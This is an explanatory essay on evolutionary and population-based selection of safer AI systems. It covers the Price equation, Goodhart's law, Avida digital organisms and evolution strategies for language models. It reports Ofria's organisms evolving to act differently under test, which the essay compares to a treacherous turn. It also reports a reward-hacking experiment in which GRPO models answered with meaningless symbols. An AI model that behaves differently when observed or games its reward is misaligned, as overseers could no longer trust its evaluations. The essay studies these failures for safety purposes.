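# Evolutionary and population-based selection of safer AI systems

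## What it means to select AI systems for safety

Evolutionary and population-based methods produce many variants of a system, test them all, and keep or copy the ones that score best. The variants may be short programs, sets of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour), prompts, or complete trained models. Engineers have used these methods since the 1960s to search for designs that nobody knew how to work out directly. Some researchers now use them to make AI systems safer by exposing the variants to attacks, faults or harmful requests and keeping the ones that still behave as they should.

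Selecting AI systems for safety is appealing partly because developers can keep a safe variant without understanding why it is safe. This is also the method's weakness, because developers can select only on test results, and a system can do well on a safety test without being safe.

### The selection loop

The loop needs variation, inheritance and selection. A developer starts with a *population*, a set of variants to compare. A *fitness function* turns each variant's test results into a score. The developer keeps or copies the high scorers, discards the low ones, changes the copies a little, tests the new population and starts again. Any change to a copy counts as a *mutation*, whether it comes from a random number generator or from a language model that rewrites the code. Inheritance means that a copy still resembles its parent after the change. Without it, selecting the high scorers in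 one generation would not improve the next.

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a difference in fitness changes a variant's chance of being kept or copied. Keeping the best 50 variants out of 100 is mild pressure, and keeping only the best one is severe.

The fitness function can be almost anything, such as the share of attacks a model resists, the number of games it wins, or a pass or fail result. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) treats it as the amount of computing resources that people allot to a program's descendants. People might choose that amount based on how well the programs do a well-defined job, or on human judgement, for instance after talking with them.

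Most neural networks get their weights in another way, from gradient descent. Here there is only one network. The training procedure computes how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, which is the slope of the error at the network's present position, and then shifts all the weights a small step downhill. Selection needs no slope. A score for each variant is enough, so selection also works on program text, prompts and the outcome of a whole game, where there may be no slope to compute. The cost is a great many tests. (Evolution strategies, which estimate a direction from randomly perturbed copies of one network, sit between the two.)

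Gradient-based training and population-based selection differ, but less deeply than they seem to. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, places them on a spectrum that runs from methods that use information from only a single set of weights to methods that use information from a spread-out population. At the population end, a regression of fitness on the variants' traits gives the direction of change, and the size of the step depends on how much the variants differ. As the population narrows towards a single point, the regression slope becomes the ordinary gradient.

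Selection can only change a population in ways that its members already vary. If all 100 variants fall for the same attack, choosing among them will not help, and the developer has to wait for a mutation that changes the response. The shared mathematics also gives no reason to think that selection is the safer way to optimise, since both methods improve whatever measure the developer supplies.

### Picking, breeding and co-evolution

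The word "selection" covers several practices. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, distinguished two of them. In subset selection, somebody picks some members of a set, such as seven apples out of twelve. In Darwinian selection, the offspring are new entities, not a subset of their parents. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, contrast subset selection with what they call generative selection, in which imperfect copying keeps supplying new variation.

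A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety results is doing subset selection. The released model can't be safer than the safest of the ten. Breeding models over generations can produce one safer than any in the starting population, because mutation adds new variants. But each generation is built from the models that passed the last test, so the effects of a flaw in the test can compound.

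Co-evolution is a third arrangement, in which two populations or models, such as attackers and defenders, improve in response to each other. The test therefore changes as the defender does. A defender that stops 95% of attacks in both generation 10 and generation 50 has adapted to different attackers, but we can't tell from the unchanged rate whether it has become safer against any others.

Price wanted one definition for every kind of selection, and he deliberately left intentions out of it. By his definition, selection occurs whenever the amount of each original member that comes through a process is non-randomly related to some property of those members. In his example, a prospector picks mineral samples by their visible gold. If silver happens to occur with gold in that mineral, the silver content of the collection rises too, although the prospector never looked for silver. When AI systems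 are selected by safety test score, the score is like the gold and actual safety is like the silver, so whether selection also increases actual safety depends on whether the two occur together in the original set of systems.

### The Price equation

The Price equation puts a number on how much silver comes along. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by average fitness, plus the average change in the trait between parents and their copies, where parents with more copies count for more. In symbols:

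$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness, a bar or an E means an average over the parents, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent and its copies. The covariance is the average of the products $wz$ minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when high fitness tends to go with a high value of the trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. (He scales fitness so that its average is one, and the division then disappears.)

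In the derivation, the offspring of a parent with fitness $w$ make up $w/\bar w$ times the parent's old share of the population, so the new average is $\operatorname{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ leaves the selection term, $[\operatorname{E}(wz)-\bar w\bar z]/\bar w$, plus the transmission term.

In a hypothetical example, we know how safe four models really are, but their developer sees only their test scores. The developer makes exact copies of each model, in numbers proportional to its score.

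| Model | Test score | Real safety | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 25% | 40% |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 25% | 30% |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 25% | 20% |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | 25% | 10% |

Selection raises the mean score from 2.5 to 3.0 but leaves mean safety at 0.5 (0.08 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.03). Mean safety does not change because both the covariance and the transmission term are zero. The covariance is the average product of score and safety, (0.8 + 2.7 + 1.2 + 0.3) / 4 = 1.25, minus the product of their averages, 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact.

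The covariance of the score with itself is its variance, here 1.25, and dividing by the mean of 2.5 gives the score's gain of 0.5. Because a variance is never negative, mean fitness without mutation can only rise or stay level, whatever the fitness function measures. Harris derives this result as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A chart of test scores climbing over the generations is thus very weak evidence of safety, since an exact-copying loop would produce one with almost any test.

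A covariance of zero in one round also may not stay zero in the next. Suppose the developer again copies the new population in proportion to score. Model A now makes up 53% of the population, the mean score rises to 3.33, and mean safety drops to about 0.47. If the developer keeps doing this, A eventually makes up the whole population and mean safety falls to 0.2.

Transmission alone can lower safety. If further training takes 0.05 off every copy's safety, the first round ends at 0.45 instead of 0.5, even though the selection term is still zero.

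Some biologists regard the equation as empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but argues that it provides a general definition of selection, which no particular model can do. The equation is useful for safety work because it identifies the quantity that matters, which is the covariance between test score and real safety in the current population. Estimating this covariance requires a measure of safety other than the test, which is hard to obtain.

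### Goodhart's law

In the table, safety is exactly 0.3 times the score for models B, C and D, but not for model A, the top scorer. A developer who had examined only B, C and D would have found a perfect correlation and had good reason to trust the test.

This kind of breakdown is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces her wording back to Goodhart's through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin.

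Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which it happens:

- **Regressional.** The score equals the goal plus noise, so the top scorers are partly just lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with model A.
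- **Causal.** Somebody acts on the score without acting on the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the fact that the score decides something.

The harm from selecting on an imperfect test depends on how the test's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error and examines whether measure and goal remain correlated among the top scorers. If goal and error are both normally distributed, this correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error has heavier tails than the goal, so that huge errors are fairly common, the correlation can turn negative, and selecting harder then makes the result worse.

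Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that, if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9 over the whole population, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is roughly the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their rough condition at 0.99 allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion, so it sets no practical limit. A developer rarely knows which case applies, because an ordinary validation sample will not contain the rare, badly misjudged variants that make up the tail.

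Selection on a test does not always backfire. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign regime in which the goal has the heavier tail and further optimisation stays useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that not every proxy becomes harmful, but it requires developers to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. A correlation among unselected models does not meet that standard. A better check is to test the selected models with a *held-out attack*, one that was not used in the selection.

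The problem also occurs outside breeding. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) analyses both language-model benchmarks and the reward models used in training as proxy measures under optimisation pressure, but does not claim that one cause explains every failure.

### Robust to what?

For simplicity, the table gave each model a single number for real safety. Many tests in this field measure *robustness*, a system's ability to keep the wanted behaviour when its weights, inputs, opponents or setting change. Robustness to one of these changes does not imply robustness to another.

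A network's sensitivity to changes in its weights is separate from its sensitivity to changes in its inputs. Consider a toy network with one weight and one input, whose output is their product. If the weight is 0.01 and the input is 100, the output is 1. Adding 0.01 to the input raises the output only to 1.0001, while adding 0.01 to the weight doubles it. If the weight is 100 and the input is 0.01, the change to the input is the one that doubles the output. The two sensitivities are also separate in real networks with billions of weights, so a test of one does not measure the other.

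Opponents differ from altered inputs because they search for weaknesses and adapt to what they find. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins every game against a population that always chooses scissors. That perfect record depends on the population, and the same player loses every game to a newcomer who always chooses paper.

A new setting can change what a system is able to do even if its weights and the requests it receives stay the same. A chat model's refusal in text to help with a break-in is little evidence of which commands it would run if connected to a computer. Extremal failures are to be expected in such settings, and *Embedded Agency* warns that they tend to involve sharp changes in behaviour with little or no notice. Deployment can also alter the setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions shifted its user's preferences, an effect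 that tests on a fixed dataset cannot detect.

Robustness to changes in a system's weights or a program's code is unusual because breeding can produce it without anyone aiming for it. Harris works through a standard biological model, "survival of the flattest", in which mutation keeps scattering offspring around a peak of high fitness. On a tall, narrow peak, most offspring land in the low-fitness area beside it. On a lower, broader one, they mostly remain viable. In his formula for two dimensions, a peak as wide as a typical mutation sustains growth at only 38% of its full height, while a peak ten times as wide sustains about 90%, so the broad peak wins even at half the height. Harris cites experiments on the evolution of viruses that support the prediction. However, the winners are robust only to the sort of mutation that occurred while they evolved. The model contains no altered inputs,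 opponents or settings, so they could not have acquired any other kind of robustness from it.

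## Digital organisms in Avida

Avida is a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed the first version in 1993, and researchers have since used it for evolution experiments that would take far too long with living things. The programs, called digital organisms, are much simpler than any AI system, and researchers bred them to study evolution, not safety. But they are useful for seeing what selection does when nobody steers it closely. In one experiment, the organisms became tolerant of damage to their own code, although no one had scored them on it. In another, they evolved to behave differently in a test than outside it.

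### How the organisms live and compete

An organism's genome is a circular list of simple instructions that a virtual processor executes in order. An experiment typically starts from a hand-written ancestor of about 50 instructions that can only copy itself, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. The ancestor makes a child by running a loop that copies its genome one instruction at a time. The copying is deliberately unreliable, so one instruction may replace another, for example, or a stretch of code may appear twice. Organisms reproduce asexually, so a child differs from its parent only by such mutations.

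Space and processor time are limited, so organisms that copy themselves quickly crowd out slower ones. An organism can copy itself faster by having a more efficient copying loop or by getting extra processor time, which speeds up its whole program. The environment supplies each organism with numbers, and an organism receives extra processor time as a reward for outputting the correct result of a logical operation on them, such as NOT or AND.

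Avida therefore has no developer who scores the organisms and picks the winners, unlike the selection loop of the previous section. Lehman and colleagues liken scoring by a fitness function to horse breeding, and competition for limited resources to natural selection. The experimenter still decides which computations earn a reward and how often mutations occur, but after that, which organisms remain depends on their own copying. Researchers here use "fitness" to mean an organism's replication rate, the speed at which it makes copies.

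Avida also records everything. Richard Lenski, a biologist who has spent much of his career evolving bacteria in flasks, told Zimmer (2005) that he got more information from an hour with Avida than from years of work on bacteria.

### Survival of the flattest

Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Lenski and Adami published the experiment on damage tolerance in *Nature* in 2001. They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, in identical environments except that one population of each pair mutated four times as often as the other. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas later repeated part of the work in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005). They give the two rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome at each replication, for 1,000 generations.

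In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. Selecting by replication rate would have kept the faster organism and discarded the slower one. Wilke and colleagues had the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at different mutation rates. Each contest began with equal numbers of both in a population of 3,600 and ran for 50 generations. In all 12 pairs, the slower organism won once the mutation rate was high enough.

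(The 12 pairs were the ones with a large gap in speed, so the result doesn't tell us what would have happened in the other 28. It does show that even a large advantage in speed can be overturned.)

The explanation is the "survival of the flattest" effect that Harris modelled. Caltech's press release on the experiment places the fast organisms on the narrow peak and the slow ones on the lower, broader one.

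A made-up example shows how the slower organism can win. Suppose a fast type makes 10 copies of itself in the time a mutation-tolerant type makes 6, and copies broken by a mutation leave no descendants.

| | Fast type | Tolerant type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies made | 10 | 6 |
| Share that work at a low mutation rate | 95% | 99% |
| Working copies at a low mutation rate | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Share that work at a high mutation rate | 30% | 80% |
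| Working copies at a high mutation rate | 3.0 | 4.8 |

At the low mutation rate, the fast type has 1.6 times as many working copies as the tolerant type, and its extra fragility hardly matters. At the high rate, the tolerant type has 1.6 times as many as the fast type. If the two start there in equal numbers, the tolerant type outnumbers the fast one by about 110 to 1 after ten such rounds.

We can also work out where the advantage changes hands. Say that each copy receives $U$ mutations on average, scattered at random, and that each mutation breaks the copy with probability $p$. The share of copies that still work is then $e^{-pU}$. Setting $p$ to 0.6 for the fast type and 0.11 for the tolerant type gives roughly the table's percentages, with $U$ at about 0.085 for the low rate and 2 for the high one. The two types grow equally fast when

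$$10\,e^{-0.6U}=6\,e^{-0.11U},\qquad\text{so}\qquad U=\frac{\ln(10/6)}{0.6-0.11}\approx 1.04$$

The tolerant type wins above about one mutation per copy. Biologists call this switching point the *critical mutation rate*. In the original experiment, it averaged about 1.4 mutations per genome and ranged from about 0.9 to 3.6, depending on the pair.

Comas and colleagues list a critical rate above 2, the mutation rate under which the slower organism had evolved, for three of the 12 pairs. Heavy mutation pushed the organisms towards tolerance, but in these three pairs the faster organism apparently still had the edge under the conditions its rival had spent 1,000 generations adapting to.

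### How solid the result is, and what kind of robustness it gives

Comas and colleagues confirmed the main effect but found the critical rate less stable than it had looked. Avida gives each organism a random priority at the start of a contest, so that they don't all try to use the processor at once. Wilke and colleagues had used one fixed set of priorities for all the contests of a given pair. When Comas and colleagues kept those sets, they got much the same critical rates. When they drew a new random set for every contest, the critical rate rose in eight of the 11 pairs they could analyse, stayed about the same in two, and fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in one. The twelfth pair showed no clear pattern. At the original population size, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to about 2.0.

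They also doubted that the effect would occur in nature. RNA viruses are among the fastest-mutating organisms, but their estimated rates are usually around one mutation per genome or lower. If real viruses needed rates above 2, as most of the digital organisms did in the repeat, they might lose their genetic information to accumulated errors before tolerance became an advantage. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, which Harris cites in favour of the effect, appeared two years after their work. I would not apply the Avida numbers outside Avida, but the direction of the effect has held up well.

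A separate Avida experiment also supports this. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* evolved 180 lineages under nine combinations of mutation rate (0.02, 0.2 or 2 per genome) and population size (100 to 50,000 organisms). The analysis kept only the 62 lineages whose most common organism could perform all four of the rewarded logic tasks, so that differences in ability would not affect the comparison. Among these, lineages with higher mutation rates tended to be more robust (P < 0.001), while population size had no direct effect.

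*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to the idea that selection favoured the less fit, which the phrase "survival of the flattest" can suggest. When mutation is rare, the fittest organism is the one that copies fastest, but when mutation is common enough, the fittest may be the one whose copies still work. Robustness is then a component of fitness, alongside speed. I think this is the right way to see the result. Nobody scored robustness, but selection could still act on it because fragile organisms left fewer working descendants.

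For someone who wants to breed safer systems, the encouraging part is that the experimenters needed no measure of robustness and no theory of what makes code robust. They only had to expose the organisms to the damage, over and over, while the organisms competed. As in Harris's model, though, this gives no reason to expect robustness to anything but random changes in the code. (The closest parallel in AI is a neural network that keeps working when its weights change slightly, the subject of the next section.)

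Robustness also had a drawback. In the 12 pairs, the tolerant organisms were more than a third slower than their rivals, and they lost at low mutation rates.

Another problem appears over longer periods. Lehman and colleagues describe early experiments in genetic programming, in which researchers evolve programs to solve a problem. The programs kept growing until testing them made the whole process extremely slow. Much of the added code had no effect on what a program did. It persisted because it made random mutations less likely to hit code that mattered, so bloated programs had a better chance of producing unharmed offspring. The bloated programs were no better at the task. Because most mutations no longer changed anything, helpful mutations also became rarer, and the population needed far more generations to improve.

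Something similar happened when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate. Evolution turned mutation off, although the researchers had expected it to find a useful rate. This protected the organisms in the short run, since most mutations are harmful, but stopped them from adapting later. A developer who breeds models for resistance to change should probably expect a similar problem, because a variant that resists harmful changes may also resist corrections.

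### Organisms that behaved differently under test

In the other episode, from the same line of research, Ofria wanted to study mutation tolerance by itself. But his organisms were also evolving to perform more of the rewarded computations, which made them copy faster, and this effect was hard to separate from mutation tolerance. He therefore decided to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate.

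We know what followed from Ofria's own anecdote in Lehman and colleagues' collection. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the best, with the contributors as co-authors. They describe the collection as fact-checked, but they were looking for surprising stories, and Ofria's account doesn't include the number of runs, any measurements or a comparison population. It can therefore show that this happened, but not how often to expect it.

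Ofria first tried testing every mutant. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. With every improvement removed, replication rates should have stayed flat.

Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so they passed as no faster than their parents. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than before.

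The behaviour that Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead" in front of a predator required no cunning. A mutation that made copying depend on the inputs could arise by chance, and Ofria's filter then gave it an enormous advantage. Organisms that were fast everywhere risked deletion, while those that were slow everywhere passed the test but lost out to faster neighbours afterwards. Organisms that were fast only outside the test passed it and then outcompeted the others. Before Ofria introduced the filter, stopping in response to particular numbers would have brought no benefit, so the test itself created the selection pressure to behave differently when tested.

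In hindsight, the filter also had an obvious gap. It deleted mutants that copied too fast but kept those that seemed unable to copy at all, which should have looked odd. Checking for this would have caught organisms that stopped copying completely during the test, but not one that slowed to exactly its parent's speed.

Next, Ofria drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the normal environment, so organisms could no longer use them to tell the test from the normal environment. This helped, which is some evidence that he had diagnosed the problem correctly, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded computations only some of the time. One that performed a computation half the time had a 50% chance of not doing so during its test, and therefore of surviving. Then, in the normal environment,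 it or its descendants would sometimes perform the computation and copy themselves faster.

These organisms no longer needed to detect the test. They behaved the same way everywhere, and the test was too short to catch them reliably. One response would be to test each mutant more often. If a mutant performs the forbidden computation half the time, ten independent tests will miss it only about once in a thousand. But a mutant that performs it 5% of the time will pass all ten tests about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). More testing would thus make the unwanted behaviour rarer and less beneficial to the organisms, but it would still favour those that showed it rarely enough to pass.

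The two failures need different remedies. If organisms respond to a difference between the test and normal conditions, the tester can make the test more like normal conditions. This does not help when the behaviour is rare, in which case the tester needs more trials or a way to observe the organisms after the test.

For his last change, Ofria took the second route and had the system track replication rates along each line of descent, deleting in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. By his account, this finally worked, perhaps because passing a brief test at birth no longer protected an organism from later deletion. We don't know whether organisms would have evolved a way around this measure too in a longer run.

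Other stories in the same collection also involve selection exploiting a flaw in a test. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, was given a sorting program to fix and a test that checked only whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. Anyone running that program would notice at once that it was useless. Ofria's first cheaters were harder to spot because their test results looked exactly as he wanted, and only the rising replication rates in the main population revealed them.

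That difference is why the story has spread among people who worry about AI. Muehlhauser presented it as a real example of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well under test and differently once it is free to act. People often think of it first as a comparison for evaluation awareness in language models. The comparison holds for the selection pressure but is weaker for the mechanism, because the organisms had only a crude response to fixed numbers and later a kind of coin flip, with no understanding of what a test was.

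Ofria also had an advantage that AI developers often lack. He could measure every organism in the environment that mattered to him, and a failed filter would only spoil an experiment. A developer tests a model before release partly to avoid discovering its faults in use. If the developer measures nothing beyond those tests, there may be no other data to show that they have stopped working.

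## Choosing network weights with evolution strategies

The Avida organisms became tolerant of damaged code because they competed while their code kept mutating. Evolution strategies (ES) put a similar pressure on neural networks during training. The method tests randomly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored best, which favours weights that still work after a random change. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied a simple version to deep networks in 2017, and since 2025 several groups have used ES on language models with billions of weights.

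ES matters for safety because networks trained with it are said to tolerate changes to their weights and to be less prone to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measurement without doing what the developer wanted to measure. There is good evidence for the first claim in a small network, but the second rests mostly on one small experiment.

### The algorithm

One round of the version that most recent work uses has four steps:

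1. Draw $N$ random perturbations $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$. Each is a list of random numbers, one for every weight in the network, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make $N$ copies of the network and add $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets how far the copies lie from the original.
3. Run every copy on the task and record its score $R_i$.
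4. Move the original weights $\theta$ by the average of the perturbations, each weighted by its copy's score.

In symbols, with $\bar R$ for the mean score, $s$ for the standard deviation of the scores and $\alpha$ for the learning rate:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad Z_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

If a network has a single weight of 2.0, the noise scale is 0.1, and the four draws are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, the copies have weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.05 and 1.95. If they score 8, 2, 6 and 4, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised scores are about 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Multiplying each normalised score by its draw and averaging the results gives about 0.78. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to about 2.04.

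ES uses the four copies only to work out where to move their parent, then discards them and draws a new set. This is still selection in Price's sense, because the average in step 4 is the covariance between score and perturbation divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which matches the selection term of the Price equation apart from scale. With only a few copies, part of that covariance is due to chance.

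### The average score of a cloud

ES climbs the average score of the whole cloud of copies, not the score of the network in the middle. The quantity it maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\operatorname{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

To see why, write $z$ for the weights of one copy. The density of copies at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z-\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the density itself times $(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$, and $z-\theta$ is just $\sigma\varepsilon$. So the slope of the cloud's average is

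$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\operatorname{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

Step 4 estimates the right-hand side from $N$ samples. Subtracting the mean score doesn't change the expected direction, because the perturbations have mean zero. The remaining constants change only the length of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, the noise scale is 1, and the score is zero except on a peak and a distant plateau. The peak has height 10 and extends 0.1 to each side of its centre, while the plateau has height 6 and extends 2 to each side. If the cloud of copies is centred on the peak, only 8% of them land on it, and their average score is about 0.8. If the cloud is centred on the plateau, 95% land on it, and the average is about 5.7. ES therefore rates the plateau far above the peak, although the best network is on the peak.

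This depends on the noise scale. At 0.05, the peak averages about 9.5 and the plateau 6, so the peak wins. Their averages are equal at a noise scale of about 0.12, which corresponds to the critical mutation rate in Avida.

The average can also be misleading. If the score dropped to zero within 0.1 of the plateau's middle, a cloud centred on that gap would still average about 5.2, more than it would if it moved a little to either side. ES would settle there, and a developer who released the network at the centre of the cloud would release one that scores zero.

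### The walking robot

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Lehman, Chen and colleagues argued that ES is more than an indirect way to measure the ordinary gradient. Finite-difference methods measure the gradient by changing the weights a tiny amount and seeing how the score responds. The group argued that ES has a different goal because it makes larger changes.

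They first ran both methods on artificial landscapes with two weights. One was a hill with a hole of zero score at its summit. With a noise scale of 0.16, ES settled with the centre of its cloud in the hole, as in the example above. At 0.002 it stopped at the edge, much as the finite-difference method did. Another landscape was a ridge that rose as it narrowed. Finite differences followed it to the end, while ES with a large noise scale stopped partway because too much of its cloud was falling off the sides. So the preference for broad regions can reduce performance.

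The main experiment used a standard test in which a neural network controls a simulated humanoid robot and earns points for walking fast and efficiently. The network had about 167,000 weights. The researchers trained it in three ways, each to a score of about 6,000, a level that counts as a competent walk:

- **ES**, with a noise scale of 0.02.
- **A genetic algorithm**, which kept the best 5% of 12,501 networks in each generation and copied them with random mutations about nine times smaller than the ES noise.
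- **TRPO**, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that makes no random changes to the weights at all.

They then took ten networks from each method, made 1,000 randomly perturbed versions of each, and ran each version 100 times. Their robustness score was the median score of the perturbed versions divided by the score of the unperturbed network, so a score of 0.5 means the typical perturbed version did half as well. The ES networks were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01).

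The genetic algorithm is the closest of the three methods to breeding, and its networks were the least robust. TRPO networks did better even when the researchers perturbed the genetic algorithm's networks only by the small amounts they had met in training. Mutation and selection alone are evidently not enough to produce robustness. A likely reason is that the mutations were too light, since tolerance in Avida was an advantage only under heavy mutation. The researchers could not use larger mutations because the genetic algorithm stopped learning with them.

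The noise scale for ES came from Salimans and colleagues, who had chosen it for performance, so nobody had tuned the method to look robust. But the test applied the same kind and size of noise that ES had trained on, so it shows only that ES achieves what its objective describes. The researchers left open whether the tolerance would carry over to noise in the environment or to new opponents.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) responds to Lehman and colleagues with a short proof. If both methods use the same perturbations, their estimates differ only by the score of the central network times the average perturbation, which shrinks to zero as the population grows. The proof looks sound, but it doesn't address the distinction Lehman and colleagues were making. It applies to finite differences with perturbations as large as those of ES, and such a method would also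 increase the average score of the perturbed networks. They were contrasting ES with finite differences that use tiny perturbations, and they agreed that ES behaves like ordinary gradient-following when its noise scale is small.

### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which first appeared in 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES to adjust every weight in language models of up to 14 billion weights, with a population of only 30. Earlier work had needed populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights. For years most researchers had assumed that ES could not work on large language models, because random search among billions of weights seemed hopeless.

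Memory was the main practical obstacle. Storing 30 perturbations of a model with billions of weights would take 30 times the memory of the model. The researchers instead stored the seed of the random number generator, from which they could recreate each perturbation exactly. They added each perturbation to the model one layer at a time, tested the model, and then subtracted the perturbation. During the tests the model always chose its most probable next word, so that differences in score came from the weights and not from random sampling.

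Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 44 from 28, 3, 4 and 52 by answering 28 + 52/4 + 3. They trained seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared ES with PPO and variants of GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses the gradient to make the better ones more probable, whereas ES tries out changes to the weights themselves.

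ES scored highest on all seven models, by 1 to 17 percentage points, using the same settings for each. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model. With ES, they also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and a 3-billion-weight model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku.

However, the lead over reinforcement learning seems to depend on who runs the comparison. Even within the paper, one implementation of GRPO brought the smallest model to 0.5% and another to 13.0%, close to the 14.4% of ES. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the work with the same ES implementation and a different one for GRPO. They used two models and four tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. Hoy,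 Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, then found ES slightly ahead on all four of their tasks when they gave it 300 steps. The Countdown results show how much the comparison varies:

| Test | Model | ES | Best reinforcement learning result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
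| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the small Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result from ES but disagree about how well GRPO can do. It is fair to conclude that ES is competitive with GRPO, which is surprising, but not that it is better.

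### The reward-hacking experiment

To compare side effects, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was based on conciseness and not directly on correctness, which made reward hacking an obvious risk. In the first version of the paper, the training set had two questions, one of which was to add 3 and 5, and the evaluation set had eight.

Developers usually guard against this sort of hacking with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. When GRPO had no penalty or a very small one (a weight of 0.01), it sometimes produced models that answered with a few meaningless symbols. At a weight of 0.0167, the hacking did not appear and the mean reward was 0.911. Without any penalty, ES reached a mean reward of 0.889 with one noise scale and 0.919 with another, and none of its runs showed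 hacking. Its models also stayed closer to the original, with KL divergences of 0.27 and 0.81, compared with 1.59 for GRPO at a weight of 0.0167.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to the cloud of similar networks that ES evaluates. They argue that a hacked solution usually lacks the high-scoring neighbours that ES needs. They add that GRPO samples every word at random, which gives it many chances to find a single word that exploits the reward.

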